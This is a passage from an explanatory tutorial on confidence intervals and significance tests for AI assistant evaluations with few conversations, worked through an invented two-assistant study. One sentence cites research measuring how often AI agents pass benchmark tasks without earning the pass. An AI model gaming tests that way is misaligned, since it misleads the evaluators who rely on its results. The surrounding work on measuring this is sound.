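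*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents that search the web, mostly with 64 runs per question. On GAIA, a set of tasks that require reasoning and tools, ρ ranged from 0.30 for GPT-4o on the hardest level to 0.77 for GPT-5 on the easiest. At ρ = 0.30, repeated runs of ten tasks could be worth up to 33 independent tasks, so repeats help more when an assistant is inconsistent.

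The paper also gives a standard error formula that divides by the total number of runs as if they were all independent. This is the mistake that the design effect is meant to prevent, and it contradicts the variance formula the paper gives later. Zhou and colleagues found that pooling runs this way on their programming problems made intervals about half as wide as they should be for conclusions about new problems.

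### Clustered standard errors

Miller recommends a correction from the social sciences called the clustered standard error. A cluster is a group of related results, such as all the runs of one scenario. The formula is

clustered SE = √[SE² + (1/n²) × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)]

where SE is the ordinary standard error, n is the number of conversations, s̄ is the mean score, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different conversations in the same cluster. If two runs of a scenario both score above the mean, or both below it, their product is positive and the standard error grows. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one.

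When every scenario has the same number of runs, an easier method gives almost the same result as the clustered formula: the tester averages each scenario's runs and calculates an ordinary standard error from those averages. With ten scenarios, the clustered formula's result is about 5% smaller, because it divides by 10 where the ordinary formula divides by 9.

Scenarios can form clusters too. If five of A's ten scenarios were the same hotel booking with only the city changed, they would mostly test the same thing, and the tester should treat them as one cluster. In a study with human users, each person's conversations form a cluster. Schessl's 202 conversations came from four people, so they form only four independent clusters.

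Clustered standard errors work poorly with few clusters. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of models' cultural values, cites a rule of thumb from econometrics that they need about 50 clusters. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of small sets of pass-or-fail results with known true success rates, in which some clusters were harder than others, and checked how often each method's interval contained the true rate. On small data sets, intervals based on clustered standard errors contained it less often than they should have. Only a Bayesian method that modeled the clusters had the right coverage at every sample size.

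Their method works like this:

1. Draw many random pairs of numbers. The first is a possible overall success rate, and the second sets how much success rates differ between clusters.
2. For each pair, calculate how probable it makes the observed number of successes in each cluster.
3. Redraw from the pairs, choosing the more probable ones more often.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the redrawn success rates.

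The comparison favored this method somewhat, because the simulated data came from the model the method assumes. Bowyer and colleagues also tried data that didn't match the method's assumptions about overall success rates, and the method's coverage was still generally at least as high as that of the standard intervals. The method handles only successes and failures. For graded final scores with few scenarios, it is simpler to average each scenario's runs and apply a small-sample interval to the averages.

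The invented study has one run per scenario, so A and B each have ten independent conversations as long as the scenarios are unrelated. Because A and B share scenarios, their twenty conversations make ten independent pairs.

### What repeats reveal about reliability

Repeated runs add little precision about new scenarios, but they can show whether an assistant is consistent. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) used them this way in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They took tasks that a user would normally state in one message and split each into pieces, which a simulated user revealed over several turns. In an example from the paper's first version (Laban and Hayashi, 2025), the user first asks how long before a boy is ready for a snowball fight, and only later mentions how fast he makes snowballs and how fast they melt.

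The researchers prepared 600 instructions across six kinds of task, including code, mathematics and summaries. They tested 15 models in three settings: the whole instruction in one message, its pieces listed in one message, and its pieces spread over a conversation. Each model attempted each instruction ten times per setting. This produced more than 200,000 simulated conversations and cost about $5,000.

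The ten scores for each instruction give an average, an "aptitude" and an "unreliability". Aptitude is the 90th percentile, or roughly how well the model does on a good run. Unreliability is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Each measure is then averaged over the instructions.

Suppose one model always solves 60% of the instructions and never solves the rest, while another solves every instruction in six runs out of ten. Both average 60%, but the first has an unreliability of 0 and the second has an unreliability of 100. One run per instruction would not be enough to tell them apart.

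Average performance was 39% lower in conversation than when models received the whole instruction at once. Aptitude fell by about 16%, while unreliability more than doubled. On average, a model's good and bad runs of the same instruction differed by 50 points out of 100. This measure of unreliability is crude for pass-or-fail tasks, because an instruction gets the maximum of 100 whether the model solves it in two runs out of ten or in eight.

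Running each of the 600 instructions ten times also doesn't produce 6,000 independent conversations. *Found in Conversation* (2026), which trains models to do better on these tests, says that having roughly 100 instructions per task limits its precision, even though ten runs of each give about 1,000 conversations.

Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's replies are, doesn't solve the problem. Laban and colleagues found an unreliability of about 30 even at a temperature of zero. Miller advises against changing the temperature just to reduce variance, because it changes the behavior being tested. In one of his examples, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. At a temperature of zero, it always gives its more likely answer, so the within-question variance disappears but the between-question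 variance triples. The total variance for a single run stays the same, and repeating the questions no longer reduces it.

The 15 models included GPT-4.1, o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all now old. Laban's team later tested models from GPT-5 onward, and the average drop was 33%, down from 39%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026), where simulated users also revised their requests, accuracy fell by up to about 30%.

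The finding about unreliability has held up less consistently. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) applied the same measures to ten models that answered questions with or without retrieved documents. With documents and the full conversation history, unreliability rose for all ten models, by 5 to 8 points. Without documents, aptitude fell and unreliability stayed the same. So a drop in average performance doesn't by itself show that an assistant has become less consistent. None of these results covers models released in late 2026.

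### Succeeding once, every time or on average

Repeated runs also make it possible to measure how often an assistant succeeds in at least one of k attempts, or in all k. Researchers often write these as pass@k and pass^k. If the chance of success in a scenario is p and the runs are independent, then

at least one success in k runs = 1 − (1 − p)^k

success in all k runs = p^k

An assistant with a 70% chance of success in every scenario would succeed at least once in five runs 99.8% of the time, but in all five only 17% of the time. An assistant that always succeeds in seven scenarios out of ten and never in the other three would score 70% on both measures. The tester therefore has to calculate both measures within each scenario before averaging, because putting the overall success rate into the formulas would give the wrong answer for the second assistant.

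A tester with more than k runs can estimate the figures by counting groups of k runs. Suppose B succeeds in three of five runs of a scenario. Those runs form ten pairs. Nine pairs contain at least one success and three contain two, so the estimated chance of succeeding at least once in two attempts is 90%, and the estimated chance of succeeding both times is 30%.

The at-least-one measure suits tasks where there is a way to recognize a good attempt, such as running a program's tests. It is less relevant to conversations, because the user would have to start over each time and know which result to trust. The all-of-k measure is more useful for an assistant that handles the same kind of request every day, where occasional failures matter. The average over runs, rather than either of these measures, describes what a user should expect from one conversation.

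Reporting the best run instead of the average can be very misleading. The highest of five draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. A's within-scenario variance is 1.2, a standard deviation of about 1.1, so keeping the best of five runs per scenario would raise A's mean from about 6.6 to about 7.9 without making its users any better off.

The same effect inflated the best-of-five success rates in the abstract of Acikgoz and colleagues' paper. Each is the success rate of the best of five runs, not the share of dialogues that succeeded in at least one run. The standard deviation across runs was 2.10 points for the version that asked clarifying questions and 0.92 for the version that didn't. Even if the two had been equally good on average, choosing each version's best run would have put the clarifying version about 1.4 points ahead.

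The paper also gives the average for the clarifying version as 58.40 ± 2.10. The ± 2.10, which is easy to mistake for a confidence interval, shows only how much the result varied between runs on the same 1,000 dialogues. It doesn't include the uncertainty from testing those dialogues and not others.

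## Putting an interval on one assistant's results

B succeeded in eight of its ten conversations. If the scenarios are unrelated, these are ten independent results, and a tester can use them to estimate how often B would succeed across all similar scenarios. The estimate is 80%, and a confidence interval shows how far off it could be. The formula in most introductory textbooks gives an interval of 55% to 105%, but a success rate can't exceed 100%.

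### The textbook interval

The textbook formula gives the Wald interval. It takes the success rate p in n conversations and adds and subtracts a margin:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The square root is the standard error of the success rate. The formula uses 1.96 because 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its center. For B, the margin is 1.96 × 0.126, or about 25 percentage points. If an assistant succeeded in all ten conversations, 1 − p would be zero, so the margin would also be zero and the interval would run from 100% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues found both faults in real results from a 20-question test of tool use and a 15-question mathematics competition.

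The Wald interval also misses the true value too often, though a tester can't see this from a single result. Suppose an assistant's true success rate is 50% and a tester runs ten conversations. The interval contains 50% only if the assistant succeeds in three to seven of them. That happens 89% of the time, so the nominal 95% interval has 89% coverage.

Running more conversations doesn't reliably fix this. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated that coverage at a true rate of 50% is 95.1% with 17 conversations, 90.4% with 18 and 91.9% with 40. Coverage varies this way because successes come in whole numbers, and adding one conversation changes which counts give an interval that contains the true rate. Some textbooks allow the formula if the expected numbers of successes and failures are both at least five or ten. Forty conversations at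 a true rate of 50% meet either threshold, with 20 of each expected, but coverage is still about three points below 95%.

### The Wilson interval

The Wald formula calculates the standard error as if the observed rate were the true one. Edwin Wilson published a better method in 1927. The tester considers every possible true rate, θ (theta), and keeps it if the observed rate is within 1.96 standard errors of it, using the standard error that θ itself implies:

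|p − θ| ≤ 1.96 × √(θ(1 − θ)/n)

If B's true rate were 50%, the standard error would be 0.158. The observed 80% is 0.30 away, or 1.90 standard errors, so 50% is inside the interval. A true rate of 45% would be 2.2 standard errors away, so it is outside. At the upper end, the interval includes 94% but not 95%.

There is no need to do this by trial and error, because squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation whose two solutions are the ends of the interval. With x successes and z = 1.96, they are center − margin and center + margin, where

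center = (x + z²/2) / (n + z²)

margin = z / (n + z²) × √(x(n − x)/n + z²/4)

As z² is 3.84, B's center is 9.92/13.84, or 0.717, and its margin is 0.227. The Wilson interval is 49% to 94%.

The interval's center is almost what B's success rate would be with two extra successes and two extra failures. This shifts the interval toward 50%, but by less as the number of conversations grows. *Approximate is Better than "Exact" for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions* (Agresti and Coull, 1998) turns this into a shortcut that adds two successes and two failures and then uses the Wald formula. For B, that gives 10 successes in 14 conversations and an interval of 48% to 95%. With a perfect record, the shortcut's upper limit can still exceed 100%, so the tester has to cap it there.

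Agresti and Coull also show that the Wilson interval is narrower than the Wald interval whenever the observed rate is between 15% and 85%. B's Wilson interval is 45 percentage points wide, and its Wald interval is 50. The Wald interval's problem in this range is therefore its position rather than its width, because it is centered on the observed rate, which may be far from the true one.

### Exact and Bayesian intervals

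The Clopper-Pearson interval, often called "exact", uses the probabilities of the possible success counts directly instead of approximating them with a bell curve. Its lower end is the true success rate at which B would have a 2.5% chance of eight or more successes, and its upper end is the rate at which B would have a 2.5% chance of eight or fewer. B's interval is 44% to 97%.

This method guarantees at least 95% coverage whatever the true rate is, which makes its intervals wider than necessary most of the time. The extra width is acceptable when an interval that is too narrow could do harm, such as in a claim that an assistant rarely gives dangerous advice.

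A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, which is a statement of how plausible each success rate was before the test. A uniform prior treats all rates from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. After x successes in n conversations, the plausibility of each rate follows a beta distribution:

Beta(1 + x, 1 + n − x)

B's distribution is Beta(9, 3), and its middle 95% runs from 48% to 94%. A tester who accepts the prior can say there is a 95% probability that B's true rate is in this range. Many people mistakenly interpret an ordinary confidence interval this way. A prior based on the previous version of B could give a narrower interval, but readers would then have to agree that the old version was a good guide to the new one.

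| Method | 4 of 10 (A) | 8 of 10 (B) | 10 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 10% to 70% | 55% to 105% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 17% to 69% | 49% to 94% | 72% to 100% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 12% to 74% | 44% to 97% | 69% to 100% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 17% to 69% | 48% to 94% | 72% to 100% |

For 40 or fewer results, Brown and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval with the Jeffreys prior, which gives extra weight to rates near 0% and 100%. The Wilson interval is easier to calculate by hand. A report could say, "B succeeded in 8 of 10 conversations (80%, 95% Wilson interval 49% to 94%)." Including the counts lets readers apply another method if they prefer one.

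### How the interval narrows

Intervals are usually widest when the observed rate is near 50%. At exactly 50%, the Wilson margin simplifies to z / (2√(n + z²)), which gives these intervals:

| Conversations | Wilson interval at an observed 50% |
|---|---|
| 10 | 24% to 76% |
| 20 | 30% to 70% |
| 50 | 37% to 63% |
| 100 | 40% to 60% |

Going from 10 conversations to 100 reduces the margin from 26 points to 10. A margin of 5 points would take about 380 conversations. These counts assume the conversations are independent, so repeated runs of the same scenarios don't narrow the interval this fast.

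### When something never happens

Testers often want to put a limit on a rare failure that they didn't see at all. If its true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest rate that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing none is

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if an assistant makes no unauthorized purchases in 50 conversations, its true rate could still be as high as about 6%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 conversations with no unauthorized purchases.

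The rule of three gives a one-sided 95% limit. For a two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval, Agresti and Coull give an upper end of about 3.69/n. Both approximations are a little high in small samples. For example, neither A nor B succeeded at turn 1 in ten conversations. The rule of three puts the upper limit on each one's turn-1 success rate at 30%, while the full formula gives 26%.

The Wilson interval also works when the count is zero. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026), which measures how often AI agents pass benchmark tasks without earning the pass, uses Wilson intervals because its groups of tasks are fairly small and many of its rates are close to zero. A Wald interval for a group with no such passes would run from 0% to 0%.

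### How often the intervals are right

Agresti and Coull calculated average coverage over all true rates from 0% to 100%, for intervals that were supposed to have 95%:

| Results | Wald | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64.1% | 95.5% | 99.0% |
| 15 | 81.9% | 95.3% | 98.0% |
| 30 | 87.5% | 95.2% | 97.3% |
| 100 | 92.2% | 95.1% | 96.5% |

Replacing 1.96 in the Wald formula with a larger multiplier meant for small samples barely helps. With 15 results, it raises coverage from 81.9% to 83.7%.

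Bowyer and colleagues used simulation to run a similar test for language model evaluations. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0% and 100%. For each rate, they generated 200 data sets of each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 independent questions). Then they counted how often each method's interval contained the true rate. Even with 100 questions, the 95% Wald interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson interval and the Bayesian interval with a uniform prior stayed close to 95% at small sizes too.

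This design suits the Bayesian method, as did Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of clustered results. When they instead bunched the true rates around 50%, 83% or 17%, the Bayesian intervals were too wide in small samples, which is safer than too narrow. The problem faded fairly quickly as the samples grew.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) reports simulations run to choose the default methods for evalstats, a free software package for analyzing AI evaluations. The simulations used twelve true success rates from 2% to 98% and samples of 15 to 100 results, with 2,000 simulated data sets for each combination. With 15 results, coverage was 69.1% for Wald, 95.6% for Wilson and 98.6% for Clopper-Pearson. The Wald figure is much lower than Agresti and Coull's 81.9% for the same sample size, mainly because seven of the twelve rates were at most 10% or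 at least 90%, where Wald does worst.

Arawjo also drew small samples from large sets of real benchmark results, treating the full set's average as the true rate. With samples of 15 results, coverage was 84.9% for Wald and 96.1% for Wilson. The simulated rates were therefore a harder test than typical benchmarks, but Wilson did better than Wald on both.

### Why the bootstrap is too narrow

Many testers use a percentile bootstrap because it seems to make no assumptions. For A's mean score it would work like this:

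1. Draw ten scores at random from A's ten final scores, putting each one back before the next draw.
2. Average them.
3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

In Arawjo's simulations with 15 pass-or-fail results, intervals made by resampling the results contained the true success rate only 69.4% of the time, about as bad as Wald intervals. An assistant with a true success rate of 2% has a 74% chance of failing all 15 conversations. Resampling 15 failures can only produce more failures, so the interval is then 0% to 0% and misses the true rate.

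The fault is less severe with graded scores, but the bootstrap interval is still too narrow. Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, gives two reasons. Ten scores differ less from their own average than from the true mean, and the bootstrap doesn't correct for this, which makes the interval about 5% too narrow. It also ignores the uncertainty in a standard deviation estimated from so few scores, which narrows the interval by another 13%. If scores follow a bell curve, a 95% bootstrap interval from ten of them misses the true mean 4.8% of the time on each side instead of 2.5%, so its coverage is about 90%. With five scores, coverage is about 85%.

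Hesterberg says that people have it backward when they use the bootstrap for small samples and classical formulas for large ones. One way to correct the bootstrap interval for a small sample is to take a wider range of the resampled averages. With ten scores, the interval would run from the 0.86th percentile to the 99.14th, instead of from the 2.5th to the 97.5th.

Owen (2025), in *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean*, compared several more elaborate versions of the bootstrap on samples of 2 to 20. The popular "bias corrected accelerated" version often had coverage far below 95%. The bootstrap t, which divides each resampled average's error by that resample's own standard deviation, had good coverage but very long intervals. If every score in a resample is the same, its standard deviation is zero and the division gives infinity. This is more likely with whole-number scores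 like A's and B's, because several conversations can share a score. Owen saw infinitely long intervals with as many as 19 observations of count data. His proposed version avoids them by weighting the observations randomly without dropping any.

Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 results. The Wilson formula is easier than the bootstrap, so there is little reason to bootstrap a single assistant's success rate at any sample size.

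### Whether to report anything below 15

The evalstats package refuses to report any statistics for fewer than 15 items. It would print nothing for the invented study, which has ten.

Arawjo explains that the analysis needed a cutoff and that the simulations only loosely informed the choice of 15. At that size, it was hardest to control false positives without losing the ability to detect real differences. Other researchers had also found that methods for correcting an automated judge work poorly with very few human labels. These are good reasons for caution about comparing assistants and correcting judges, but they have little to do with an interval for one assistant's success rate. For that, the paper's appendix recommends the Wilson interval for 10 or more results.

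*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), on testing agents that operate computers, recommends Wilson intervals for success rates and describes their coverage as close to 95% with as few as three runs. Bowyer and colleagues, whose simulations used as few as three questions, also recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small samples.

Coverage can still be poor at particular true rates, though, even when the average is close to the nominal level. Suppose an assistant's true success rate is 98.3%. It will succeed in all ten conversations about 84% of the time, and the Wilson interval of 72% to 100% will contain the true rate. With nine successes, the interval is 60% to 98.2%, which just misses the true rate, so coverage is only about 84%. Agresti and Coull found that such dips occur over a small share of the possible rates. With five results, Wilson coverage is below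 90% for about 4% of true rates, and with ten results for about 2%.

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) reports a milder worst case for the Wilson interval, 89% coverage at a sample of 11 and a true rate of 95%. Its tests probably missed the deepest dips in coverage because they are so narrow. The paper favors Agresti and Coull's shortcut, whose coverage never fell below 92.5% in those tests. A tester who expects a success rate very close to 0% or 100% should use the shortcut or Clopper-Pearson.

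A valid interval from five conversations is more useful for some questions than for others. Suppose a company will release an assistant only if it succeeds at least 90% of the time, and the assistant succeeds in one of five conversations. The Wilson interval is 4% to 62% and the Clopper-Pearson interval is 1% to 72%, so the company can decide against release without running more conversations. If the assistant succeeds in three of five, the Wilson interval is 23% to 88%, which is too wide to show much about how good the assistant is. That interval is still worth reporting, because a reader who sees only "60%" may think the estimate is precise.

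A cutoff makes sense for software that runs a set of comparisons automatically. But someone reporting one assistant's success rate by hand can give a Wilson interval for five or ten conversations, as long as the count is next to it.

### The mean final score

The usual interval for an average is the t interval:

mean ± t × (standard deviation / √n)

The multiplier t is larger than 1.96 because the tester has to estimate the standard deviation from the same few scores. It is 2.78 for five conversations, 2.26 for ten and 1.98 for a hundred. A's mean is 6.6 with a standard error of 0.60, so its interval is 5.2 to 8.0. B has the same mean, but its scores vary less, so its standard error is 0.45 and its interval is 5.6 to 7.6.

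The t interval is exact if scores follow a bell curve. Scores from 0 to 10 can only approximate one, and the formula doesn't account for the scale's limits. If an assistant scored 10 in nine conversations and 6 in the other, its mean would be 9.6 and its interval 8.7 to 10.5. If it scored 9 in all ten, the interval would have zero width.

The lack of width is a serious problem when failures are rare but severe. Suppose an assistant scores 9 in 95% of conversations and 0 in the rest, for a true mean of 8.55. Ten conversations will contain no failure 60% of the time, and the interval will then be 9 to 9. Owen cites a rule of thumb for how many scores the t interval needs to achieve at least 94% coverage:

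n ≥ (5.66 × skewness)²

Skewness measures how lopsided the scores are, with 0 for a symmetrical distribution. A skewness of 1 requires about 32 conversations, and this assistant's skewness of about 4.1 (ignoring the sign) requires about 550. You cannot tell from the sample when the rare failures that cause the skewness are missing from it.

Arawjo recommends a logit-t interval for scores with a fixed minimum and maximum. One way to calculate it is:

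1. Divide the mean and standard error by 10, so that the scale runs from 0 to 1. Call them m and s.
2. Convert the mean to log(m / (1 − m)), which stretches the scale near its ends.
3. Add and subtract t × s / (m(1 − m)).
4. Convert both ends back to the 0–10 scale.

This interval can't leave the scale, and it extends further on the side with more room. It is 5.1 to 7.8 for A and 5.5 to 7.5 for B, close to the t intervals. For the assistant with nine 10s and a 6, it is 6.9 to 10.0, which better reflects the uncertainty from ten conversations, because one more poor result would have changed the mean a lot. If all the scores are the same, the standard error is zero and this calculation fails too, so evalstats switches to a Clopper-Pearson interval.

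In Arawjo's simulations with 15 scores on a continuous scale, the t interval had 87.9% coverage and the logit-t had 95.4%. These simulations included deliberately difficult cases, such as sets in which 70% of the scores were zero. On a five-point scale, where the simulated scores were less extreme, coverage was 94.5% and 96.1%. The plain t interval is therefore acceptable for A and B, whose scores are mostly in the middle of the scale. The logit-t is better if scores bunch near 0 or 10.

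Other methods guarantee at least 95% coverage for any scores with known limits, but Owen notes that their intervals are much wider. One of them, based on Hoeffding's inequality, has a margin of 4.3 points for ten scores on a 0–10 scale. It would give A an interval of 2.3 to 10, which is almost useless.

### Turns to success

If every conversation continues until it succeeds or reaches the turn cap, each point on the success-by-turn curve is an ordinary success rate, so the Wilson interval applies. B had succeeded in four of ten conversations by turn 4 (17% to 69%) and in eight of ten by turn 8 (49% to 94%). A's interval is 17% to 69% at both turns.

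Each of these intervals covers a single turn. The chance that all eight contain their true values is lower than 95%, but higher than it would be for eight separate experiments, because the same conversations contribute to every turn. A tester who mainly cares about success by turn 4 should name that turn in the protocol.

When some conversations stop early, survival software usually calculates the standard error of the curve with Greenwood's formula:

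SE of S(t) = S(t) × √(Σ d / (r(r − d)))

For each turn up to t, r is the number of conversations still running without success, and d is the number that succeed on that turn. If no conversation stops early, this reduces to the Wald standard error and has the same problems. In the earlier example, where a server fault cut off B's conversation on scenario 9, the estimated share not yet successful by turn 8 is 12%, and the plain interval runs from −10% to 34%.

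A tester can work out how many complete conversations would give the same standard error and put that number into the Wilson formula. Here the number is about 8.5, which gives an interval of 54% to 98% for success by turn 8. The method is approximate and still assumes that the fault was unrelated to how the conversation was going.

The median is even less certain. B's median was turn 5, but a standard 95% interval for the median of ten results runs from the second smallest to the second largest, which for B is from turn 2 to somewhere beyond the cap. We can't tell from these results whether B typically succeeds almost at once or needs more than eight turns.

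When no conversation stops early, restricted mean turns is the average of one number per conversation (turns to success, or 8 for a failure), so the t interval applies. A's mean is 5.8 turns, with an interval of 3.8 to 7.8. B's mean is 5.0 turns, with an interval of 3.3 to 6.7.

These intervals are less reliable than those for the final scores. Six of A's ten values are exactly 8 and the other four are 2 or 3, so their distribution is far from a bell curve. All the information about speed in A's data comes from four successes. If one of A's failures had been a success at turn 2, its restricted mean would have dropped from 5.8 to 5.2.

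The method becomes unreliable with fewer successes. An assistant with one success at turn 2 and nine failures has a restricted mean of 7.4 and a t interval of 6.0 to 8.8, though the measure can't exceed 8. The logit method, on a scale from 1 to 8, gives 4.3 to 7.9. With no successes, the t interval is 8 to 8. But the Wilson interval for zero out of ten includes true success rates of up to 28%, and if all those successes came at turn 1, the restricted mean would be about 6.1. With only a handful of successes, listing the turns at which they came is more useful than relying on an interval for their speed.

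The average over successes alone can look more precise than it is. A's four successes average 2.5 turns, with a t interval of 1.6 to 3.4. That is the narrowest interval for turns in the study, partly because it leaves out the six conversations in which A never succeeded.

### What no interval covers

All these formulas treat the ten scenarios as a random sample of what users will ask for. Testers more often write scenarios themselves or choose ones that seem interesting. If they leave out users who change their minds halfway through, for example, B's interval of 49% to 94% doesn't apply to those users, and no adjustment to the formula can fix that.

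A biased judge can put the true value outside the interval. B finished with a score of 7 or more in seven of ten conversations, which gives a Wilson interval of 40% to 89%. If the judge scored every conversation one point too high, B's four 7s should have been 6s, and only three conversations really succeeded. That success rate, 30%, is below the interval. Running more conversations makes this worse by narrowing the interval around the wrong rate. For example, 700 successes out of 1,000 would give an interval of 67% to 73%.

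The formulas also don't account for whether the testers chose the threshold before or after seeing the scores. For seven successes out of ten, the Wilson formula gives 40% to 89% in both cases, so readers need to know which applies.

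## Comparing two assistants on few conversations

The Wilson interval for the success rate is 17% to 69% for A and 49% to 94% for B. Comparing the assistants requires an interval for the difference between their success rates. The overlap between the two separate intervals, from 49% to 69%, is a poor guide to whether the assistants differ, although many readers would conclude from it that the results show no real difference.

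### Why overlapping intervals mislead

Greenland and colleagues give an example of two averages whose 95% intervals run from 1.04 to 4.96 and from 4.16 to 19.84. The intervals overlap, yet a test of the difference gives p = 0.03.

Two intervals stop overlapping only when the estimates are further apart than both margins added together. That is too strict, because chance seldom pushes one estimate far up and the other far down in the same study. For independent results,

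SE of the difference = √(SE of A² + SE of B²)

which is always smaller than the two standard errors added together. If both are 1, the intervals separate when the estimates are 3.92 apart, but a difference of 2.77 is enough for p = 0.05.

Greenland and colleagues do allow two shortcuts. If the 95% intervals don't overlap, p is below 0.05. If one interval contains the other's estimate, p is above 0.05. Neither shortcut applies to A and B, because their intervals overlap but B's 80% is outside A's interval and A's 40% is outside B's. *Contrasting Diversity Values* found in simulations that checking whether 84% intervals overlap came closest to matching a test at the 5% level. A's 84% Wilson interval is 22% to 62% and B's is 58% to 92%. These barely overlap, so the difference probably falls just short of significance.

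A related mistake is to test each assistant against an older version and then compare the p-values. Greenland and colleagues describe two trials that both found a difference of 3, but with standard errors of 2 and 1, so the p-values were 0.13 and 0.003. If assistant A beats the old version "significantly" and assistant B doesn't, B may still be as good as A.

### With only the totals

Sometimes a reader has only the totals, 8 of 10 and 4 of 10, or the assistants faced different scenarios. The totals give an estimated difference of 40 percentage points. The textbook interval, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, runs from 1 to 79 points, so it excludes zero. This interval has the same faults as the Wald interval for one assistant.

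A better interval, which Robert Newcombe published in 1998, starts from the two Wilson intervals. Its lower end combines the distance from B's estimate down to B's lower limit with the distance from A's estimate up to A's upper limit:

lower end = 0.40 − √((0.80 − 0.49)² + (0.69 − 0.40)²) = −0.02

The upper end uses the other two limits and comes to 0.67, so the interval is −2 to 67 points. These results are consistent with B being far better than A, and barely consistent with no difference.

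Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.17 for the same totals. There were 12 successes in the 20 conversations. If the assistants were equally good, every set of ten results would be equally likely to be B's, and B would have eight or more of the successes 8.5% of the time. The p-value is double that, to allow for an equally large lead by A.

### Comparing within scenarios

The invented study has more to go on than totals, because A and B faced the same ten scenarios:

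| | B succeeds | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 4 | 0 |
| A fails | 4 | 2 |

Six scenarios gave both assistants the same result and so favor neither. The other four split them, and B won all four.

McNemar's test treats each split as a coin toss. If A and B were equally good, the probability that four splits would all go the same way is 2 × (1/2)⁴, so p = 0.125. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (Srinivasan and Menzies, 2026) applies this to benchmark size. When all m splits favor one assistant, the p-value is 2 × (1/2)^m, which is 0.0625 for five splits and 0.031 for six. The exact test therefore needs at least six splits to reach 0.05. With n scenarios, the smallest gap in success rate that can be significant is 6/n, which is 60 percentage points for ten scenarios and 12 for fifty.

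With few pairs, the exact test gives far fewer false positives than the 5% it allows. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) calculated an average false-positive rate of 0.9% across 2,525 settings with 10 to 30 pairs. They recommend a "mid-p" version, which subtracts the probability of the observed result from the exact test's p-value. For A and B, that gives 0.125 − 0.0625 = 0.0625. The mid-p version needs five one-sided splits to reach significance at the 5% level, while the exact test needs six. Unlike the exact test, it doesn't guarantee a false-positive rate of at most 5%, but its rate never exceeded 5% in the 9,595 settings they tried.

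Many textbooks also give a version based on the normal distribution. It divides the difference between the two split counts by their sum's square root. Here that is 4/√4 = 2, which gives a p-value of 0.046. The same four scenarios therefore give a p-value of 0.125, 0.0625 or 0.046, depending on the test.

These figures differ because the exact p-value is calculated only over repeats of the study that also have four splits, and in one out of eight of those, all four would go the same way. Most repeats would have some other number of splits. If A and B were equally good and each scenario had a 40% chance of splitting them, the bell-curve version would give a false positive in 4.9% of all ten-scenario studies, and the exact version in 0.4%. Fagerland and colleagues found that the bell-curve version's false positive rate exceeded 5% in 29% of their settings, though never by more than 0.4 percentage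 points. Mid-p is a sensible default, as long as the tester names it in the protocol.

A split can also come from chance in a single run. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) includes a retest of Anthropic's Opus 5 on the same 18 items. The totals were 9 and 8, but the model's verdict changed on seven items. Comparing one assistant with itself can therefore produce seven splits, though these went almost equally in both directions.

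### Intervals for a paired difference

Bowyer and colleagues also simulated comparisons between two models and counted how often each method's interval contained the true difference between them. In one set of simulations, the models' results were independent. In the other, both models answered the same questions, and their results were usually correlated because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other.

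In small samples, the textbook interval contained the true value far less often than its stated level, and so did the bootstrap interval in the paired simulations. For independent models, an interval for the odds ratio based on Fisher's test contained the true value often enough in every case but was too wide. Bayesian intervals did well throughout, so the paper recommends a paired Bayesian method.

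The Bayesian approach also gives a probability that one assistant is better. If every success rate is equally plausible beforehand, and the analysis ignores the pairing, the probability that B has a higher success rate than A is about 96%. This figure comes from the same totals as the Fisher p-value of 0.17, though it sounds much stronger, and it depends on the prior. If A and B were two versions of one product, a tester would expect similar success rates, and a prior that reflected this would give a lower probability.

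Arawjo later tested more methods on paired pass-or-fail data and chose the Bonett-Price interval as the default for the evalstats package. It adds one imaginary split in each direction and two scenarios to the total. B then wins 5 of 12 scenarios outright and A wins 1 of 12, and the interval is

5/12 − 1/12 ± 1.96 × √((5/12 + 1/12 − (4/12)²)/12)

or −2 to 69 points. The table gives coverage in Arawjo's simulations for intervals meant to have 95%:

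| Method | Average coverage | With 15 items | Worst setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile bootstrap | 78.1% | 62.9% | 1.0% |
| Paired Bayesian (Bowyer and colleagues) | 97.4% | 98.6% | 89.0% |
| Newcombe | 97.8% | 98.7% | 91.0% |
| Bonett-Price | 97.9% | 99.2% | 91.7% |

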